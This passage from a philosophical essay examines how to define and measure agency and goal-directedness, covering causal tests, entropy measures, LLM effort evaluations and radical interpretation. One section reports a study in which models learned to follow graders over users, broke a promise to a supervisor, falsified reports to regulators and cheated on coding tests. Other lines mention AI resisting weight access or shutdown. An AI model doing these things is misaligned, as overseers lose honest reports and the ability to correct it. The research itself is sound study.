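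Rajcic and Søgaard go further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that behavior doesn't settle how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not later. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, but others always remain. A second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move can depend on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. In their view, measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model used to study it.

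The argument about cheese shows that goals are not sharply defined, but it does not show that they depend on the observer. If a mouse reaches the cheese in maze after maze, nobody can reasonably say that it is trying to avoid cheese and choosing its moves well. The argument from several mice is about what people can compute, and a quantity can have a definite value even if it is too hard to calculate.

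### A frame is not an opinion

Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h relative to a train going 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, and if two people use the same frame but give different speeds, at least one of them is wrong.

The results from the grid are relative in the same way. Anyone who uses the same devices, agents and record will find that the direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by 944 to 1. Even someone who expected only one triangle in a hundred to be an agent would end up about 90% sure that this one is. Anyone who wanted to reach the opposite conclusion would have to change the devices or the agents and say how.

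Evidence can also favour one frame over another. On the path where the triangle changed direction, agents that could switch goals had a prediction loss of 30.30, while agents that couldn't had a loss of 92.14. Lower is better, so this is a good reason to allow switching. Evidence can't decide between frames that predict equally well, as two may when the only question is whether a stick is part of the person holding it. The comparison with speed also has a limit, because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has found one for agency.

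Rajcic and Søgaard would rather avoid attributing goals when safety is at stake. One of their examples is a language model that might try to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. They propose observing such systems in realistic simulations with other agents, which doesn't require deciding what the systems want. But they acknowledge that people may later use the systems in new ways, which the simulations would have to anticipate. People attribute goals partly to predict behaviour in untested situations, so anyone who relies on simulations instead needs another reason to expect the simulated behaviour to carry over.

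## Can goals be found by changing what a system's actions lead to?

Knowing someone's goal helps us predict what she will do in a new situation, because she will change her behaviour if a different action would now serve that goal better. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Discovering Agents* to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

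A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent. It reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. You couldn't learn this by watching the rock in the original pipe, so applying the definition takes experiments, or at least thought experiments.

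### A mouse on ice

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. A quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the graph is choice → position → cheese.

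A clockwork toy that always set off to the right would have the same graph. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a "mechanism variable", which specifies how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for the cheese is how often it is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can change the first two and see whether the policy changes as well:

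| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of getting it by going right | Chance of getting it by going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

The experimenter keeps each change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A mouse that wants cheese will then switch sides when either mechanism changes, while the toy will keep going right.

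The slipperiness of the ice and the cheese's location both affect the mouse's policy, but only the cheese is its goal. To show this, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse's policy then stops depending on how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter also breaks the link between choice and position by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the policy then stops depending on where the cheese usually is, the mouse had been adapting to the cheese's location because of what its choice would lead to. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility without anyone specifying either in advance.

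Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent finds its best policy after any combination of changes, and another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on earlier ones in any way. Real animals and programs meet such conditions only roughly. If a mouse is too slow to learn that the cheese has moved, the procedure will not detect an agent.

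The procedure can also fail when there are several agents. If a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, it treats them as a single agent. It can miss an agent whose action directly affects only someone else's payoff.

### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat already on the wall won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

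"Discovering Agents" treats trained networks the same way. Training would have produced a different policy if actions had led to different results during training, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. The paper considers it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

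This explains why a thermostat seems to have a purpose, but it is a problem for anyone worried about AI systems after training, since a network that no longer learns can still skilfully pursue the wrong target. However, the definition doesn't exclude every trained network. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them that their actions now have different consequences. A language model can also read about such a change and act differently, even if its weights stay the same.

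The definition also seems to include things that few people would call agents. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant suggested that gradient descent is an agent acting on the parameters it adjusts. For example, if someone replaces the 2 in (x² − 2)² with a 3, the square-root program moves its estimate toward √3 instead of √2. If changing the estimate had no effect on the function, the slope would be zero and the program would not change the estimate. Altair agreed that gradient descent fits the definition, but thought this was far from the ordinary meaning of "agent". A ball in a valley seems to fit too, since it would roll somewhere else if someone reshaped the valley.

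Whether a system's policy has changed, or only its input, depends on which variables count as mechanisms, and the definition doesn't settle that. One could say that the program's policy is always "move downhill" and only its input has changed, but the mouse's policy could likewise be described as always "go where the cheese is most likely to be". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, make this criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They show that one can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included.

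The result also depends on which ordinary variables the graph includes. If it leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept this and describe the choice of variables as a frame.

Within a frame, the method can still correct mistakes. For example, a system that recommends online content might push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In an ordinary causal graph, the system then appeared to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers often build user models from data on how people respond to recommendations. If people's opinions shifted in a different way, the user model would change, and so would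 the system's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how goal-directed a system is, and this measure doesn't need mechanism variables. Following Dennett, they treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that ascribing a goal to it helps predict its behaviour.

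For a given utility function, they predict the behaviour of a noisily rational system, or noisy maximizer. In a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the maximizer chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so it adds the fewest extra assumptions about the system. The measure is therefore called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

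MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it has observed, *n* is the number of available actions and π_β is the noisy maximizer. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The formula measures how much better π_β predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does, using the β that predicts best.

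Suppose a system takes the better of two options 90% of the time. The noisy maximizer that predicts it best also does so 90% of the time. If the options are worth 1 and 0, this requires a β of ln 9, or about 2.2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits

A uniform guess gives −1 bit, so the system's MEG is 0.53 bits. MEG would be one bit if the system always took the better option and zero if it chose at random. Making the better option worth 10 instead of 1 divides the best β by ten and leaves MEG unchanged.

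The score measures evidence, so it adds up over repeated choices. Twenty independent choices by this system would provide about 10.6 bits on average, so the noisy maximizer makes the record roughly 1,600 times as probable as random choice does. But random choice is a weak baseline, because a machine wired to press the left button every time would score a full bit per press for whatever that button brings. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices is a harder test because it includes simple rules of this kind.

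A system that takes the *worse* option 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems negative scores. This helps only if the observer already knows which outcome counts as success.

### When nobody knows the goal

If the utility function is unknown, the observer specifies a class of candidates and takes the highest score among them. If the candidates depend only on whether a mouse gets cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse prefers to have cheese, prefers not to, or doesn't care. The candidates must not depend on the system's own actions, because a utility function that rewards whatever the system does would then give every deterministic policy the maximum score. This is why MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards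 the text it writes.

They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to get from one end of the top row to the other without falling off a cliff in between. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They calculated one score using the actual reward and another using the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, which they searched for with a small neural network. The scores use natural logarithms, so about 0.69 equals one bit.

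In the first experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. At a randomness setting of 10%, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. At 50%, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, and the researchers varied the number of squares that counted as the goal:

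| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is usually weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the network probably missed the best function, since the actual reward scored higher than any function the network found.

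The measure therefore detected that the agent was steering towards something, but the best-scoring function was often not the reward the agent had been built to maximize. Blocking the nearest squares and letting the agent adapt would show whether it also valued the others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with interventions like those in "Discovering Agents". The combination might also fix another weakness. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

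They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect an end only through certain means, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those means as towards the end. For example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week. But a high score can't show which of the two the agent ultimately wants, whereas breaking the link between position and cheese did show this for the mouse.

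### Do language models do their best?

A weak chess player who tries hard may still lose to a strong one who hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

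In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5.

To estimate the 17 cm, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers that someone with the same errors would build. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes despite random changes to their actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

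The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

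The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. The order was also similar in a separate test of how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

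These models are now several generations old. The study also left out reasoning models, because they often made up the results of their own actions. More fundamentally, the method can't discover a goal, because it measures effort towards one that the researchers wrote in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once might be making little effort or pursuing one of these other goals quite well.

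### Whom does a model serve?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look for a goal that developers didn't intend. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores a model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers or users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave the same way.

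To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about graders. They didn't just put the new information in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Instead they trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what graders and users want, not how AI models respond. The measure is

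grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when graders prefer them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers describe both parties' preferences because describing only one party's hadn't worked in earlier trials. When models learned that one party liked a certain style, they generalized that preference to the others.

They first tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version served. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured graders, perhaps because that training had been less effective. The method also worked on a version whose training by Redwood Research, an AI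 safety organization, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The researchers then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The models' tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership.

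They also taught models from an early and a late stage that graders and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it turned out to need for its task:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
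| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in a task where the models could falsify reports to regulators. If the late model had been tested only with graders that rewarded honesty, it would have looked fairly trustworthy.

Of these studies of language models, this one comes closest to finding a goal. Like the mouse experiment, it changes what actions lead to, or at least what the model believes they lead to, and then checks whether the policy changes. The evidence that training strengthened the tendency comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have had side effects. If the method found no gap in a new model, it could mean the model doesn't follow graders or the documents didn't work. The comparison also covers only the parties the researchers chose, so something else might influence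 the model more than any of them.

Even a large gap doesn't reveal the model's final goal. The model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, or to keep training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks.

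Breaking a link, as with the mouse's position and the cheese, might help here too. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that its scores no longer affect its training or anything else. If the model still did what the grader rewarded, it would seem to value the scores themselves, and if it stopped, it probably valued them as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues didn't try this, and it would work only if the model believed the documents.

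## Can a theory of how agents should choose come before a theory of what they are?

Three methods for identifying agents rely on a theory of good choices. Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking works only if a model that wants a grader's approval does what it believes the grader rewards. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents find their best policy, and MacDermott and colleagues score a system by comparing it with a noisy maximizer. But principles of choice seemed to need a definition of an agent first, because nobody can tell from the principles alone which systems they cover.

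The view that a definition has to come first could mean any of three things:

- Principles for agents are meaningless until someone defines "agent".
- The principles have a meaning, but nobody can apply them without a definition.
- The nature of agents is what justifies the principles.

A park rule about dogs shows the difference between understanding a rule, applying it and justifying it. People understand "keep dogs on a lead" without being able to define a dog. A warden who meets a wolf hybrid may need a definition to apply the rule. But no definition of a dog would justify the rule, which exists to protect the ducks. By contrast, "a good knife is sharp" does seem to follow from what a knife is.

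### Restating alignment in Flint's terms

When Flint published his definition of an optimizing system, Rohin Shah tried to restate the main ideas of AI alignment in its terms. He defined a task as an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system with that target. It performs better if the system reaches the target faster or withstands more disturbances.

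| Term | Usual meaning | Shah's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Ability in many areas | Solving many varied tasks well |
| Wireheading | Tampering with one's own reward signal | Solving the odd task of making the number in some register as high as possible |
| Inner alignment | A trained system's own goal matches the intended one | The system and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants |
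| Outer alignment | The training objective captures what people want | None |
| Intent alignment | The system is trying to do what its user wants | None |

Shah could also make an argument for AI risk without mentioning utility functions. As AI systems become more general, people will use them for more tasks, and the systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance, including attempts to switch them off. People could therefore end up with a system that robustly steers towards a target they didn't want. Shah was glad that expected utility maximization became just one possible design.

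Some of the restatements need conditions that Flint's definition doesn't include. Shah counts only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and not getting the air molecules into one particular arrangement, but Flint's definition doesn't distinguish between the two. Accounting programs also count as optimizing AI, because a program and its user together reliably produce correct accounts. Shah suggested requiring the system to succeed whatever the people around it do.

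Intent alignment was harder because it depends on what a system is trying to do, and Flint's definition leaves out motives. Flint suggested that an intent-aligned system might be one that achieves the user's goal in a wide range of favourable environments but could fail after an unlikely mistake. He then conceded that this misses the point, which is to look inside the system and understand its goals. Another reader brought up mild optimization, in which a system picks at random from the outcomes that score well enough on a rough measure of what people want, in case the top-scoring outcome exploits a flaw in the measure. Defining this requires a score for each outcome, which a target set doesn't provide.

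The trouble with outer alignment made Shah think the concept mattered less, but he counted the trouble with intent alignment against Flint's framework. He couldn't have learned from the definition which to give up, so he must have relied on a prior view of which ideas were worth keeping.

This is good evidence against the claim about meaning. Shah and Flint understood "intent alignment" well enough to see that the framework didn't capture it, so the term had a meaning before anyone defined it in physical terms. The choice of definition only determines which principles people can state in its vocabulary.

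### From expected utility to success

Ramana Kumar, Abram Demski and two philosophers tried to connect Flint's definition with the standard theory of choice. They wanted to know when an observer could infer from an agent's goal what is likely to happen. Knowing that something maximizes expected utility is almost no help in predicting this, because even a rock maximizes some utility function.

They started with the set of all possible histories of the agent and its surroundings, and gave each history a utility and each set of histories a probability. They then used a version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns a desirability to any proposition *p*, including one that describes an act:

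Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the different ways *p* could come true. If someone who cycles home has a 70% chance of arriving dry (desirability 10) and a 30% chance of arriving wet (desirability 0), then cycling home has a desirability of 7. An agent maximizes expected utility by performing the act with the highest desirability.

They hoped to prove that as such an agent gets more acts to choose from, it and its surroundings form a more robust optimizing system. They also wondered whether maximizers take shorter paths to their targets. Path length might distinguish a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube in few turns from one that finds the solution by chance.

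They set up the proof but didn't finish it, partly because they couldn't settle what an act is. The agent might choose which set of histories comes true, or it might choose the rules by which the system changes. Or it might just be part of the starting state, in which case one would compare starting states that contain a maximizer with those that don't. This last option treats the agent as a physical object like any other, but it fits Jeffrey's theory least well.

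Flint's target set has to be small, but its size is also hard to measure. The natural measure is the set's probability, but if a capable agent is pursuing the target, the target is probable and so not small. Using the probabilities that would hold without the agent brings back the problem of choosing a default distribution. A reader suggested measuring the unpredictability of the final state instead, but for continuous quantities the usual measure, entropy, depends on the units. The position of an object that is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre line has an entropy of 0 bits in metres and about 6.6 bits in centimetres.

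The two philosophers also hold that possibilities and probabilities exist only relative to somebody's beliefs. If so, the configuration space is part of an agent's picture of the world, and the target set is a goal that an agent has chosen. The group accepts this because they want to know when treating something as a maximizer helps an observer predict it. But explaining agents as a kind of optimizing system would then be circular, since the explanation would already contain an agent.

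Any theorem of this kind would also need an assumption about the agent's beliefs. A woman who is certain that her keys are in the kitchen maximizes expected utility by searching only there, even if she left them in the car. The theory of choice determines what she should do given her beliefs, but whether she finds the keys depends on where they are.

### Starting from an ideal

One can also begin with the principles and ignore real agents, as in MacDermott's example of the perfect chess program. The rules of chess let us define perfect play by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, or if the player is checkmated. All other positions are drawn. This definition is complete, even though nobody could work through all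 the positions.

Decision theorists do something similar when they stipulate an agent with certain options, beliefs and utilities, and ask what it should choose. Causal and evidential theorists can disagree about Newcomb's problem without settling whether a thermostat is an agent. But a physical description of the world doesn't specify an agent's options or utilities the way the rules of chess specify the legal moves and what counts as winning.

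DragonGod, the critic of ideal theories, replies that it is an empirical question how much a system can learn about our universe, which starting assumptions help it learn, and which shortcuts work for common problems. DragonGod expects the answers to limit what intelligent systems can be like, and suspects that expected utility maximization is unnatural for general intelligence in our universe.

This doesn't refute the ideal, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. It is a better objection to using the ideal as advice. A chess player with two minutes left can't follow the instruction "play the perfect move". "Check whether your queen is safe" may help her more, but how much depends on which mistakes she tends to make. So people can state the ideal without describing real agents, but good advice for a limited agent depends on its limits.

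### Interpretation needs a standard of rationality

If we define agents first, as things with beliefs and goals, we may need a theory of rational choice to say which things have beliefs and goals.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charge of each particle in his body, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The question is how the physical facts determine the rest, and not how a real investigator would find out. Lewis proposes six principles, two of which do most of the work for beliefs and desires:

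- The Principle of Charity tells us to represent Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, in our opinion, while allowing for his evidence and training. If his evidence was misleading, we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made. He may also have learned to like raw eel.
- The Rationalization Principle tells us to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, then raising it should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done, given those beliefs and desires.

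Expected utility is therefore part of Lewis's account of what beliefs and desires are. He calls decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and have a true belief about emeralds, or she may mean blue and have a false one. Davidson thought nothing in the world settles which is right. To make progress, an interpreter must assume that the speaker is largely rational and look for the reading that makes the best sense of her. Dennett's intentional stance begins with the same assumption.

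According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson*, Davidson held that standards of consistency and coherence govern descriptions of the mind in a way they don't govern physical descriptions. He concluded that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. If he was right, there is no exact rule for inferring a squirrel's goals from its cells or a neural network's goals from its weights, although there could still be useful correlations.

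These views create a circle, since the principle "maximize expected utility" applies to agents, and something counts as an agent partly because it more or less maximizes expected utility. Agents can still break the principle on Lewis's view, because he requires only an approximate fit. Charity also rules out many of the stranger beliefs and desires that an interpreter could otherwise use to justify whatever Karl did.

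Davidson explains irrationality by dividing the mind into parts. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my desire causes you to want to see the flower, but it isn't your reason for wanting to. In the same way, one part of a person's mind might cause a belief in another part without giving any reason for it. A person can then be irrational in places while making sense overall.

The circle also means that disputes about how agents should choose affect how we describe them. Suppose Karl leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. An interpreter who accepts evidential decision theory can say that Karl wants as much money as possible. An interpreter who accepts causal decision theory has to say that Karl made a mistake, didn't want the extra $1,000, or believed that his choice could affect what was in the closed box. Lewis's own work illustrates the problem, because his 1974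 paper refers readers to Jeffrey's theory, which is evidential, but he later defended causal decision theory.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that existing decision theories can't do what Lewis and Davidson need. Jeffrey's theory includes a theorem that derives probabilities and desirabilities from preferences, but the preferences usually determine only the product of the two. In their example, Karla considers the proposition that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and the same proposition with Copenhagen in place of London. The table gives two interpretations of her, using made-up numbers and a scale on which a logical truth has a desirability of zero.

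| Interpretation | London: probability | London: desirability | Copenhagen: probability | Copenhagen: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 75% | 2/3 |

The products are 0.8 for London and 0.5 for Copenhagen in both rows, and one can adjust Karla's other probabilities and desirabilities so that all her preferences stay the same. But on interpretation A she thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely, and on interpretation B she thinks the London one is.

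Adding stronger conditions on preferences can determine Karla's beliefs, but ordinary people don't meet those conditions. Other theories get a single answer by using preferences that an interpreter couldn't discover from the physical facts alone. Even Karla's preference for tea over coffee is a mental state, and Lewis said little about how to infer it from her movements. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume, that there is a fact about which proposition Karla finds more likely, but it is less serious for someone willing to say that both interpretations are correct.

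The principle of charity could narrow the choice further, but it suits people better than machines. Lewis offered it as part of a theory of persons, who share much of their upbringing and biology with the interpreter. An interpreter who begins by assuming that an AI system wants what it ought to want has assumed that the system is aligned.

### Can the nature of agency justify the principles?

Constitutivists try to explain why certain norms apply to a thing, and what those norms require, by appealing to the nature of the thing itself (International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2020). Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, and David Velleman holds that action aims at making oneself intelligible. If either is right, anyone who acts is already subject to a standard and doesn't need a separate argument for accepting it. This would stop the regress in which each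 norm needs another norm to support it.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replies that one could decline to be an agent. Chess players aim at checkmate, and this aim determines which moves are correct, but a player has reason to make the correct move only if she has reason to play chess. Likewise, Enoch argues, the aim of agency gives someone reasons only if they have reason to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", someone who closely resembles an agent but lacks the aim that all agents supposedly share. The shmagent tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and asks why they should care about being an agent.

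Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that only agents can consider whether to be agents, so no one can step outside agency to decide, the way a chess player can step away from the board to consider whether to go on playing. A shmagent who demands reasons is already taking part in the practice they claim not to care about. Agency also includes every other activity, since people play chess or hold a job by acting.

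Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends constitutivism but rejects the idea that agency is inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to stop acting, but Silverstein also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and that doesn't make the office a prison. His defence depends on who is asking the question:

- An agent may ask whether to remain one, for example when deciding whether to take a nap or throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. The norm of agency can answer this, and its answer may be to stop being an agent. That doesn't undermine the norm, because she is an agent when she asks.
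- If the question is about something that isn't an agent, Silverstein thinks it makes no sense. Only things that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. One could invent the word "raction" for what rocks do, but that wouldn't create any reasons for raction.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise holds that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

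Silverstein's reply is convincing if reasons depend on the ability to reason. He acknowledges that his argument presupposes this, and that Enoch at times seems to reject it. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that norms derived from agency would bind agents, so one would still have to derive some. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, sees this as a problem for Kantian views like Korsgaard's, because specific norms don't seem to follow from agency alone. Ferrero leaves that problem aside.

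Constitutivism also needs a much narrower notion of agency than most definitions of an optimizer provide. Korsgaard and Velleman deny that a squirrel acts for reasons, but a squirrel gathering nuts meets Flint's definition, and so does a tree. Knowing that a tree tends towards its full height gives nobody a reason to help it grow. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, which is a normative description. So even if constitutivists are right that agency justifies the principles, it doesn't follow that we can define agency first without normative terms.

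### Developing both together

If a definition of agents uses principles of choice, and people need that definition to apply the principles to unfamiliar cases, it is natural to work on both at once. Physicists do this with concepts such as force, which gets much of its meaning from the laws that mention it. Lewis compares our everyday understanding of people to a scientific theory that introduces its own terms. On his view, "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from their places in the whole theory, so we can state the principles without defining these terms first.

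One could start with people, who everyone agrees are agents, and with principles that work reasonably well for them, then extend both to harder cases and revise whichever gives the less plausible result. Shah's reactions to outer and intent alignment are a small example of this. The danger is that people will adjust the definition to protect a favourite principle. Someone who didn't want thermostats' preferences to count could say that agents must search through options, solely to exclude thermostats. That requirement would be more credible if it also helped predict how systems behave when their surroundings change, or matched what researchers find inside them.

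In familiar cases, people can apply principles for agents without defining what an agent is, but in some unfamiliar cases they can't. A doctor can advise a patient without a theory of agency because they both know who the patient is, what she can do and roughly what she wants. People don't have the same shared understanding of a program that runs as a thousand identical copies. A preference utilitarian who counts the copies separately will give their preferences a thousand times as much weight as one who counts them as a single agent. Until someone decides how to count them, people can't apply "satisfy the preferences of all agents", even though they understand it well enough to see what they disagree about.
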